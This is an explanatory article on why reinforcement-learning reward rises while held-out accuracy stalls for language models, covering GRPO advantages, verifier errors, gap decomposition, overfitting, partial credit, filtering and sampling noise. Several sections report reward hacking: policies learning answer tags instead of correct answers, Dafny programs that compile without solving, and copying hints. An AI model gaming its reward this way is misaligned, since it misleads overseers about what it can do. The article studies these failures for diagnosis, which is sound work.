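# Why training reward rises while held-out accuracy stalls in reinforcement learning of language models

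## What do training reward and held-out accuracy measure?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's answer with a stored key or runs it against a set of tests, and the result determines the reward that training tries to raise. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name and the simplest version of the reward, which is a fixed amount for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The questions are usually about mathematics or programming, where answers are easy to check without a human judge.

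Training reward is the average score that the checking program gives to the model's answers on the training questions. Held-out accuracy is the share of questions kept out of training that the model answers correctly. Both should rise if the model is getting better at mathematics, but quite often only training reward does. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a run of 20 passes over the training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems. After the fifth pass, the success rate on those questions rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on 500 held-out problems stayed at around 72%. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the final training reward "often exhibits little correlation" with validation accuracy and attributes this to overfitting. That may be right for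 those runs, but the two measures usually differ in more than the questions they use, and each of these other differences can also make them diverge.

### One training step

Researchers call the model under training the policy, and treat it as a rule that gives every possible response a probability. One sum is enough to show what a training step does to it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic of this kind:

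332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = ?

The answer is 79.637. The policy receives the question inside a prompt template, fixed text that surrounds every question, with instructions to solve the arithmetic problem step by step and put the result inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around its contents. The training program then samples several responses to this prompt, each called a rollout. Egashira and colleagues sampled four per question; this example uses eight, which is also common. Sampling is random, so the eight responses differ, and on a question of medium difficulty only some reach the right number.

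The verifier then scores the rollouts. Its answer extractor finds the final answer in each one, here by reading the contents of the box, and a comparison step checks that answer against the key. If two of the eight boxes contain 79.637, those two rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns these rewards into a learning signal by comparing the rollouts with one another. Older methods train a second model to predict how much reward to expect; GRPO uses the group's own average. The advantage of rollout *i* is

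$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The mean of two ones and six zeros is 2/8 = 0.25, and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A rewarded rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and an unrewarded one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on which standard deviation is used. The sample version is 0.463, which would give +1.62 and −0.54.

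Every token of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative one less probable, within a cap on how far a single update may go. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards the whole update on one question, before that cap comes into play, reduces to

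$$g=\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the rewarded rollouts more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average for the unrewarded ones. The update makes rewarded rollouts more probable and unrewarded ones less probable, and it is largest when the group splits evenly. If all the rollouts succeed or all fail, σ = 0 and there is no update. A policy that solves a question a quarter of the time will fail all eight rollouts in about one group in ten (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10), and will learn nothing from those groups.

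In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drop the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always answers correctly or nearly always answers incorrectly. Without it, the two advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. Yu and colleagues discard groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and sample more questions until the batch is full. Neither change affects where the rewards come from.

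### What a wrong verdict does

GRPO "does not decide truth by itself", as Bay and Yearick write. It calculates only from the ones and zeros it receives. Suppose the verifier accepts any number within 10% of the answer key, a fault that Egashira and colleagues deliberately built into one of their verifiers. Suppose also that one of the two rewarded boxes holds the correct answer, 79.637, but the other holds 79.673, with two digits swapped. A third rollout also reached 79.637 but gave it in an ordinary sentence instead of a box, so the extractor returned nothing.

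| Rollout | Final answer | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.637, boxed | yes | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 79.673, boxed | no | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 79.637, in a sentence | yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 to 8 | numbers far from the key, boxed | no | 0 | −0.58 |

Rollout 2 is a false positive, a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and the update pushes towards it exactly as much as towards the correct rollout that the verifier accepts. Rollout 3 is a false negative, a correct response that the verifier rejects, and the update makes it less probable along with the real failures. Half of the "towards" direction in the formula for *g* therefore leads to an answer with swapped digits. Both errors distort the update, but they cancel in the group's average reward, which is 0.25 and so equals the true share of correct rollouts, 2 in 8.

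Training raises the probability that the verifier accepts a response. Assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct response, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) writes this probability as the sum of the probability of a correct response and the probability of a wrong response that the verifier accepts. The training objective depends only on the sum, so reward can rise while the probability of a correct response shrinks. The paper also proves that if the verdicts are the only information about correctness that enters a run, the full record of prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients has the same statistical distribution whether the accepted responses are all correct or some are wrong, because the true labels never influenced it. No monitor that uses only this record can therefore tell the two cases apart. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the training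 loop, either from a second scorer or from people who check some of the answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists four sources of verifier error: the stored answers or tests, the extractor and its configuration, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its surroundings. A wrong stored answer is a different problem from an extractor that misses an unboxed answer, but in both cases GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Some errors grow far more than others during training.

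### One function, two values

Both of the watched numbers are averages of a scorer's verdicts over a policy's responses, and one function describes them. Let *D* be a distribution of questions with their answers, *t* a prompt template and *V* a scorer. Then

$$R(D,t,V)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid t(q))}\big[V(q,y,a)\big]$$

We compute *R* by drawing a question *q* with its answer *a*, wrapping the question in the template, letting the policy π write a response *y*, scoring the response, and averaging the scores over many repetitions. Training reward is *R* with the training questions, the training template and the verifier that gives the reward. Held-out accuracy is *R* with the test questions and the test program's template and scorer. The questions, template and scorer can all differ between the two measures, and changing any one of them can change *R* by a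 large amount even if the policy stays the same.

The choice of scorer alone can change how much a model appears to improve. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) collected responses to 500 multiple-choice questions from a seven-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, then scored the same responses with two answer extractors. The measured improvement was 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only the boxed answer, and 9.8 points with one that also accepts an answer stated in the running text. Before training, the model had often written the correct letter in a sentence rather than in a box, as in rollout 3 above.

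The prompt template also greatly affects measured accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 0.0% with the DeepSeek-R1 template, 26.5% with the Qwen mathematics template, and 38.2% with the question alone. Some of that spread may come from answers that the scorer could not read, so the effects of template and scorer are hard to separate.

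The best-known demonstration that accuracy can depend on the particular questions in a test set comes from image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 points lower on the new set.

Training reward and held-out accuracy can also differ in three ways that the arguments of *R* don't cover. One is decoding, which is how a program picks tokens from the policy's probabilities. Temperature sets how often less likely tokens come up, and top-p keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In the run that *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) describes, training rollouts used a top-p of 0.95 and validation responses 0.7, both at temperature 1.0. The lower top-p makes the validation figure steadier, but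 the two numbers then measure somewhat different behaviour of the same policy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that temperature and top-p can shift measured accuracy substantially, especially on small benchmarks. The two numbers should therefore use the same decoding settings, or decoding should be counted as one more difference between them.

Training reward and accuracy can also be on different scales. Yu and colleagues reward a correct answer with +1 and a wrong one with −1, so a mean reward of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy. They then subtract up to one point for overlong responses, so converting their reward curve to accuracy requires removing that penalty and rescaling the rest.

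The last mismatch comes from filtering. If a program discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, the average reward over the remaining groups excludes the questions that the policy has mastered and those it always fails. This average can stay flat while the policy improves.

### Splitting the gap into four parts

Since the two numbers are values of one function, a chain of intermediate values connects them, with one thing changing at each link.

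| Value | Questions | Template | Scorer | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₀ (training reward) | training | training | training | |
| R₁ | training | training | test | scorer part |
| R₂ | fresh, same kind as training | training | test | seen-question part |
| R₃ | fresh, same kind as training | test | test | template part |
| R₄ (held-out accuracy) | test | test | test | distribution part |

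The gap between training reward and held-out accuracy is then

$$R_0-R_4=(R_0-R_1)+(R_1-R_2)+(R_2-R_3)+(R_3-R_4)$$

This holds exactly, whatever the policy and whatever the scorers, because the intermediate values cancel. It involves no assumption about causes.

The scorer part compares the scores that the training verifier and the test's scorer give to the same responses. It is positive when the training verifier gives higher scores. Measuring it requires running the test's scorer over stored rollouts, with no new text from the policy. Lyu did this kind of rescoring on an ordinary processor. The measurement takes little compute, which is a good practical reason to put the scorer first in the chain.

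The seen-question part is the accuracy lost when the training questions are replaced with new ones that match them in topic, difficulty and answer frequencies. The policy had this accuracy only because it had practised on those particular questions. Egashira and colleagues eliminated this part by generating new sums at every step and never repeating a question, so their training reward already measured performance on unseen questions. With a fixed collection such as MATH, someone has to find or write the matching questions.

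The template part is the change in score when the test prompt's wording replaces the training prompt's wording around the same questions. It includes the effect of any cue in the training prompt that the test prompt lacks. The distribution part is the remaining change, which comes from replacing questions like those in training with the test questions. The test questions may be harder, cover other topics, or have a different distribution of correct answers.

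Recht and colleagues similarly divided the accuracy gap they measured into parts due to adaptation to the old test set, the change in distribution and sampling error. They could not separate adaptation from the change in distribution for any single model, because nobody had fresh images from exactly the original source, so they inferred the answer from the pattern across many models. The same difficulty arises in the middle rows of the table wherever "fresh questions of the same kind" do not exist and have to be approximated.

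The total gap is exact, but the sizes of its parts depend on the order in which the template and scorer are changed. For example, suppose a policy solves 70% of questions under any wording and boxes its answers only when the prompt includes an instruction to do so, which it always follows. The training prompt includes that instruction, and the training verifier accepts only boxed answers. The test prompt omits the instruction, and the test scorer accepts answers anywhere in the response. Training reward and test accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero. Changing the scorer first makes both parts zero. Changing the template first makes the template part 70 points, because the box-only verifier now finds no answers, and the scorer part −70 points. Both orders give parts that sum to the correct total of zero.

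*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) addresses this problem in banking, where an analyst must explain why this year's loss forecast differs from last year's after several inputs changed at once. It uses the Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over every possible order, so no order is privileged and the contributions still add up to the total difference. This takes up to 2ᵏ evaluations for *k* inputs, or 16 for four. Here only twelve combinations are possible, from three sets of questions, two templates and two scorers, because the policy has not trained on any test-distribution questions unless the test has leaked into the training data. Mei and Lin advise merging inputs that depend on each other in this way, or arranging them in a hierarchy. A single order is enough for following one run over time, provided it stays the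 same at every checkpoint.

The chain ends at the test's scorer, which can itself be wrong. R₄ may be well above or below the policy's true accuracy on the test questions, as judged by an exact scorer, or oracle, and measuring the four parts carefully will not reveal the error. Errors that the training and test scorers share are even harder to notice. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* reports validation accuracy "under the same boxed-answer verifier", a common and convenient choice that makes the scorer part zero by construction. If that verifier accepts some wrong answers, training reward and validation accuracy can rise together as the policy gives more of those answers, with no gap between them.

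### When a gap becomes a divergence

Divergence is the growth in the gap between training reward and held-out accuracy since step 0. The gap itself is not necessarily a problem, since test questions may be harder than training questions, and that difference can exist before training and stay constant throughout. Each part of the gap is also measured relative to step 0, so if the scorer part is ten points at both step 0 and step 500, it adds nothing to the divergence.

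The MATH run in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* shows why the gap at a single point in training is a misleading measure of how far training and held-out results have diverged. After the fifth pass, the training figure was about three points below held-out accuracy. When the curves crossed, the gap was zero, although the training figure had already gained about three points on held-out accuracy. By the end it was about five points above, so the final gap leaves out more than a third of the growth since the fifth pass.

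Egashira and colleagues name three patterns in such runs. They plot the oracle reward, which is the average score an exact scorer gives the training rollouts, and compare it with the curve of a run whose verifier makes no errors. In a delay, the oracle reward stays below that error-free curve for much of training but ends at a similar height. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off at a lower value. In a collapse, it eventually falls, usually to a very low level. Plateaus and collapses are the patterns associated with divergence, since the reward the policy receives may be very high in both. In a delay, training reward can instead understate what the policy can do, which happens when the verifier rejects correct answers.

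Terminology varies slightly between papers. Gupta and Joshi use "divergence" only when the true reward falls while the verifier's reward rises, and "plateau" when the true reward stalls instead. Outside controlled experiments, researchers seldom have an oracle or a clean run for comparison, so they have to use held-out accuracy in place of the oracle reward, even though it also depends on the evaluation's template, questions and scorer. The right term also depends on how a run ends, because a delay and a plateau can look the same halfway through. If a run stops early, it may never be clear which of the two occurred.

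## Can they diverge through overfitting, partial credit or noise?

Training reward can rise while held-out accuracy stalls even if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. The policy may improve only on the questions it trains on. The reward may also include points for something other than a correct answer, such as tidy formatting. Some apparent divergences are measurement artifacts, which occur because the test is small or because the training program averages reward over a changing selection of questions.

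### Overfitting

A policy overfits when its success rate on the training questions rises without a matching rise on new ones. This can happen easily in RLVR because the verifier usually checks only the final answer. Training can make the right number more likely at the end of a response regardless of the reasoning before it. If there are few enough questions, the policy can also memorize the answers.

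In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on only eight questions to see when this happens. They count reward as saturated at the first step where it reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. The table gives the saturation step and the accuracy gained by then on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AMC.

| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 gain (points) | AMC gain (points) |
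|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that a slow rise in reward before saturation is associated with learning that transfers to new questions, and a fast rise with memorization. These runs fit that pattern only loosely. Llama saturated fastest and gained least, but the general Qwen model saturated in little more than half the time the math-specialized Qwen model took and gained slightly more on MATH-500.

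Their experiment with wrong answer keys is better evidence of memorization. They took 2,048 training questions and replaced some of the answer keys with the model's most common wrong answer to each question. For Llama on mathematics, the training reward curve looked nearly the same regardless of how many keys were wrong, but held-out accuracy was lower when at least half were wrong. A policy that earns reward on a wrong key has learned either that answer or the mistake behind it, and neither helps on held-out questions. Wrong keys were harder for the Qwen models to fit, and on mathematics and science these models kept their held-out gains with up to 70% of the keys corrupted.

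Rahman and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer. Among correct responses to mathematics questions, Llama's reasoning supported the answer much less often than Qwen's. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning before reinforcement learning. This made training reward climb for longer and improved held-out results when training questions were scarce, whereas fine-tuning on the same questions with only the final solutions did not. The result makes it more plausible that slow saturation itself causes generalization, but doesn't show that it does, because the fine-tuning also changes much else about the model.

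In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on a single question, copied 128 times to fill the batch. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, the same score that a set of 1,209 examples produced. Training accuracy saturated before step 100, but test accuracy kept rising long afterwards, which shows that a policy can still learn after its training accuracy saturates. With one of the examples, the average over six benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

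Another example asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts, the policy had clearly overfitted this question, and its responses to it mixed the correct calculation with unreadable text in several languages. Responses to test questions stayed normal, and the policy still scored 74.0% on MATH-500 at step 1,860.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In the wind-speed run, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8% by step 60, so nearly nine tenths of the eventual gain came before saturation. Wang and colleagues also found Llama hard to improve. The wind-speed question raised its accuracy only from 40.8% to 45.8%, and almost all their Llama runs were getting worse before step 200. But the one-example runs, which saturate quickly because they train on a single question, rule out any fixed threshold for "too fast".

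Training can still change the model after reward saturates, because saturated reward is rarely perfect. GRPO makes no update when all the rollouts in a group succeed. But if each rollout succeeds 99% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.08, so about ten of the 128 groups in each batch still produce an update. Wang and colleagues also included an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours more varied output and still has an effect when every answer is right. Without it, the wind-speed run improved little after step 150.

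Changing the answer key to the wind-speed question shows most clearly that saturated reward is ambiguous. The original key, 12.8, is slightly wrong because the answer rounds to 12.7.

| Key used for reward | Did training accuracy saturate? | Best MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (original) | yes | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (correct) | yes | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes guesses it) | yes | 57.0% |
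| a large number the model never guesses | no | 64.4% |

Three of these four runs ended with near-maximum training reward, but their test scores differ by up to 18 points. The fourth almost never earned reward, yet it scored seven points higher than one of those three. All four beat the untrained model's 36.0%, partly because the entropy bonus alone raised accuracy to 63.4%.

Training and test accuracy can also diverge before the training curve saturates. Saturation means only that the policy now earns nearly all the reward it will earn on the training questions. When Wang and colleagues trained on all 1,209 examples, training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test accuracy had stopped improving significantly at about step 1,000.

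### Reward for something other than the right answer

Many training programs add points for good formatting or partial progress, usually because a policy that never succeeds gets no signal from a right-or-wrong reward. The average reward then no longer equals accuracy and can rise without any new correct answers.

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct shows how far training reward and held-out accuracy can diverge. The training set was 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and the prompt asked for the final answer inside `<answer>` tags. One run rewarded only the tags. Another rewarded a correct number anywhere in the response, and a third combined the two rewards, with weights of 0.7 for the number and 0.3 for the tags. The accuracy column gives the share of responses whose last number is the correct answer.

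| Reward | Tags used, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Combined | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the tags-only reward, the training reward became nearly perfect while the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, when accuracy fell to 0.060. After that, almost every response had tags, so the responses within each group earned equal rewards and GRPO had no signal to restore accuracy.

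The combined reward avoided this because of how advantages are computed. Once all eight responses in a group have tags, each gets the same 0.3 points, and subtracting the group's mean removes them. The remaining differences are 0.7 times the differences in correctness, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.7. The update is then the same as with a correctness-only reward. The reward curve is still misleading, because about seven tenths of its rise from 0.381 to 0.570 came from tags (0.3 × (0.838 − 0.390) = 0.134).

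These runs used one random seed, a very small model and a test of 50 questions. The drop from 0.228 to 0.025 is too large to be explained by the small test, but it may not recur with other models. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where rewarding any response with a readable final answer raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 65.0%. Before this training, the model boxed an answer in only about 60% of its responses, and about 40% of all responses ended in repetition, which can prevent the model from reaching a final answer. A format reward can evidently help when unfinished or badly formatted responses cause a large share of the errors.

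The GSM8K experiment also tested three answer extractors on 500 responses, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the answer each response actually gave. Claude's labels matched a person's on 48 of 50 responses. Precision is the share of an extractor's accepted responses that were correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that it accepted.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
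| Correct number anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 |
| Number inside the tags | 0.957 | 0.314 |

The extractor that reads only the tags rejected more than two thirds of the correct responses, so a policy could get more reward just by using the tags. In training with this extractor as the reward, the score rose from 0.100 to 0.270 while tag use rose from 0.417 to 0.890. The share of tagged responses with the right answer rose only from about 24% to 30%. Had that share stayed at 24%, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to 0.21, accounting for two thirds of the apparent improvement.

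*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes a larger case of the same kind. A four-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching a document collection. Its reward added points for overlap with the reference answer and for grounding the answer in the retrieved text, and subtracted points for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of held-out answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum response length in case truncation was the cause, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. The model could earn the points for good search behaviour even when its answer was wrong, and those points were easier to get.

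### Two ways to reward an unfinished proof

Partial credit is especially tempting in formal verification, where complete successes can be very rare. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer writes a specification of what a program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it for every input. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny problems. A program scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise.

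| Step | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not given | 0.022 |
| 430 (best validation) | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 (end) | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Tan reads the last two rows as overfitting. Partial credit can't explain the final gap, as a short calculation shows. If *v* is the share of programs that verify, the mean reward *r* is at least *v* and at most *v* + 0.1(1 − *v*), so

$$\frac{r-0.1}{0.9}\le v\le r$$

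At the end of the run, at least 72.4% of training programs and at most 53.9% of validation programs passed verification. The gap was therefore at least 18 points, regardless of how the 0.1 partial-credit rewards were distributed.

The small credit can still influence what the policy learns. If one program in a group of eight compiles, none verifies and the other seven earn nothing, the compiling program's advantage is (0.1 − 0.0125)/0.033 = 2.65. This is the same as if it had earned 1 point, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. On problems the policy never solves, GRPO therefore reinforces compiling as strongly as it would a proof. Tan found that the model drifted towards programs that compiled without solving the task. In a later run with a larger model and up to four attempts per problem, the share of validation attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while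 the share that verified rose from 1–2% to about 10%.

Both reward figures in Tan's first run also overstate the model's ability. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Others included a helper function that already computed the answer. The validation problems had the same weaknesses, so comparing training with validation reward could not reveal them. Tan then removed tasks with poor specifications and trained again. On the filtered tasks, validation reward peaked at 0.247 at step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150, but training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090. The run failed, but the two rewards did not diverge, and more varied questions would not be the obvious fix.

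Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, had much better results with partial credit. A Dafny verifier breaks a specification into statements to prove, called proof obligations, and reports which ones failed. Their reward gives a program between 0 and 1 points for the weighted share of obligations it satisfies and adds 2 points if the whole program verifies. Programs that alter the specification, or assume what they should prove, lose enough points to score below an honest partial attempt. The training program counts the obligations before the model starts, so the model can't improve its share by giving itself easier obligations.

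The held-out measure was the share of problems with a fully verified program and an intact specification. For a 35-billion-parameter model writing code and proofs together, that share rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. An otherwise matched run with a right-or-wrong reward reached 71.0%. Ma and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its held-out score, which inflates every figure slightly but doesn't favour either reward. The gains carried over to problem sets outside training. On a Dafny version of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, the verified share rose from 67.9% to 92.4%.

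They attribute the advantage to groups in which every attempt fails, where a right-or-wrong reward gives no signal. That is probably part of the reason. But when the model only had to supply the missing proof for a correct program, the two rewards finished almost level, at 76.7% and 75.2%, even though the untrained model succeeded about as often as it did on the harder task. The two tasks may still have differed in how many problems the model could never solve, which an average success rate doesn't show.

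Verma's search agent could earn points on a wrong answer for behaviour that did not make the answer any less wrong. By contrast, Ma and colleagues' reward gives partial points only for pieces of the required proof, and a complete honest proof always scores higher than an incomplete one. Even so, the only way to know that partial credit is working is to record full successes separately from the reward.

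### Which questions the average includes

Filtering out questions that the policy always or never solves can make a reward curve too steep or too flat, depending on when the filtering happens.

Filtering before training tends to make the curve too steep. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and kept those with between 1 and 15 correct. Suppose a policy always solves 20% of some collection, never solves 30%, and solves the remaining half of the questions 50% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole collection is 45%. On the filtered training questions it is 50%. Now suppose training raises the success rate on every question of the middle kind to 90%, including new ones:

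| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training questions | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Unfiltered test questions | 45% | 65% | 20 points |

The curves diverge by 20 points without overfitting or scoring errors. The test includes questions that the policy already answers correctly or has no chance of learning to answer, and such questions were filtered out of the training set. Filtering the test questions the same way, using the untrained model's responses, would remove most of the difference.

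Filtering during training has the opposite effect. If a question's success rate is *p* and each group has *K* rollouts, Tan gives the probability that the group has mixed results as 1 − *p*ᴷ − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. Dividing the reward from the mixed groups by this probability gives the average that appears on the chart:

$$\bar r_{\text{kept}}=\frac{p-p^K}{1-p^K-(1-p)^K}$$

| True success rate | Groups of eight kept | Average reward in kept groups |
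|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.82 |
| 99% | 8% | 0.87 |

The filtered average can never exceed 7/8, because groups with eight successes out of eight are excluded. It can also stay flat while the policy improves. If a policy starts at 50% on every question and then learns to answer half of them correctly every time, its true success rate rises to 75% while the filtered average stays at 50%. The average from before filtering is therefore the better one to compare with test accuracy.

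The training loss can mislead for the same reason. Verma describes a run with a 32-billion-parameter model in which the loss was exactly zero on 70% of steps, because the answers in each group were either all correct or all wrong. The model was learning steadily from the other 30%. A flat reward curve can therefore mean that the policy has stopped learning or only that few groups are mixed. The share of mixed groups helps to distinguish the two. In Verma's runs, reward and test scores also trailed other signs of learning by about 50 to 100 steps. The lag may differ in other runs, but ten flat steps are weak evidence that learning has stopped.

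### Sampling error

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions with one response each, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest at 50% accuracy. The last column gives the margin for the difference between two scores from separate tests of that size, which is √2 times the margin for a single score.

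| Questions | Margin on one score | Margin on a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (one year of the AIME competition) | ±17.9 points | ±25.3 points |
| 50 | ±13.9 | ±19.6 |
| 265 (Tan's validation set) | ±6.0 | ±8.5 |
| 500 (MATH-500) | ±4.4 | ±6.2 |
| 1,319 (the full GSM8K test) | ±2.7 | ±3.8 |

Two checkpoints usually answer the same questions, so a paired comparison, which looks at the questions where their results differ, can detect smaller changes. Sampling several responses per question reduces the noise from randomness in the responses, but not the uncertainty from testing on a small set of questions, such as thirty.

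Some of the results above look weaker beside these margins. In the GSM8K experiment, the last-number extractor was the most accurate of the three, but the model trained with it got only 32% of 50 test questions right, against 46% for the untrained model. The difference is seven questions, or about one and a half standard errors, and one run is not enough to establish that training with an accurate scorer made the model worse.

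Tan's divergence is also less certain than it looks. Validation reward fell by 4.2 points after step 430, well within the margin of error for 265 problems. Step 430 also had the highest of about a hundred validation scores, and the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates the true value. Even if the true value had been flat over the last 20 evaluations, the best of them would be expected to score up to 5.7 points above it. Training reward is noisy too, because each step used only 16 problems. If 0.752 is the average from a single step, its margin of error is between 7 and 21 points, depending on how similar the eight responses to each problem are. The model may well have overfitted, but an average over the last 50 steps would be much better evidence than the final row of the table.

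Choosing a checkpoint by its test score creates the same problem. Verma's search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset at what looked like its best checkpoint. The same checkpoint scored 55.6% on 500 questions. On a training chart, a lucky peak followed by ordinary scores looks the same as the start of overfitting.

A larger test doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds end at different accuracies, and Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between them. To detect a true difference of Δ between two training methods with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

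$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where σ is that standard deviation. A 5-point difference takes 16 runs per method, and a 2-point difference nearly 100. Most of the experiments in this section had far fewer, so their large effects deserve much more trust than their rankings of similar methods.

Sampling error has a predictable size, so it can be ruled out when the gap between two scores is large enough. Verma evaluated the same search-agent checkpoint twice, with 500 questions per dataset, and got averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error is too small with that many questions to explain a gap of nearly eight points. Verma suspects a difference in the question files, the answer extraction, the search index or even the saved checkpoint, but has not yet found the cause.

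## What can the policy learn from the prompt template?

GRPO reinforces any use of the prompt template that earns reward. If the test prompt lacks the part of the template that helped earn reward, training reward can rise without held-out accuracy rising as much.

"Prompt-template leakage" is a convenient name for this, but the phrase has no settled meaning. "Prompt leakage" often means that a chatbot reveals its hidden instructions, and "data leakage" that test questions have got into the training data. In what follows, prompt-template leakage means that the training prompt carries a cue to the rewarded answer that the test prompt lacks. The cue can be the answer itself, a hint to it, or an incidental detail that happens to predict it. A policy can also come to depend on the exact wording of a prompt that contains no cue. That is template dependence rather than leakage, but both show up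 in the template part of the gap. Three invented prompts show the difference:

| What the training prompt contains | Training prompt | Test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The answer or a hint | A box holds 12 pencils. How many are in 14 boxes? Worked solution: 14 × 12 = 168. | The question without the solution |
| An incidental cue | Set B. Is 221 a prime number? (In training, the answer to every Set B question is no.) | The question without "Set B" |
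| Particular wording but no cue | What is 15% of 80? Write the result after the words "Final result". | Put your answer in a box. What is 15% of 80? |

If a policy has learned to copy the worked solution, it must do the multiplication itself when the solution is removed, and it may instead guess or copy another number. A policy that has learned to answer "no" to Set B questions may never have learned to look for factors (221 is 13 × 17), in which case it can only guess without the label. A file name or the answer to a worked example could serve as the same kind of cue. In the percentage question, the policy has learned to calculate, but it may do so less reliably after an unfamiliar instruction, or write "Final result: 12" when the scorer looks for a boxed answer. The position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question can also be a cue, but this cue comes from how the answers are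 distributed rather than from the template.

### Hints that contain the answer

GRPO reinforces copying because copying succeeds more often than solving. Suppose the prompt for a hard problem includes the answer. Three of eight rollouts copy it and earn a reward of 1. The other five try to solve the problem, and one succeeds. Since half the group is rewarded, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of +1 and each unrewarded one −1. The average advantage is +1 for copying and (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6 for solving. The update makes attempts to solve the problem less likely overall, even though one of them was correct.

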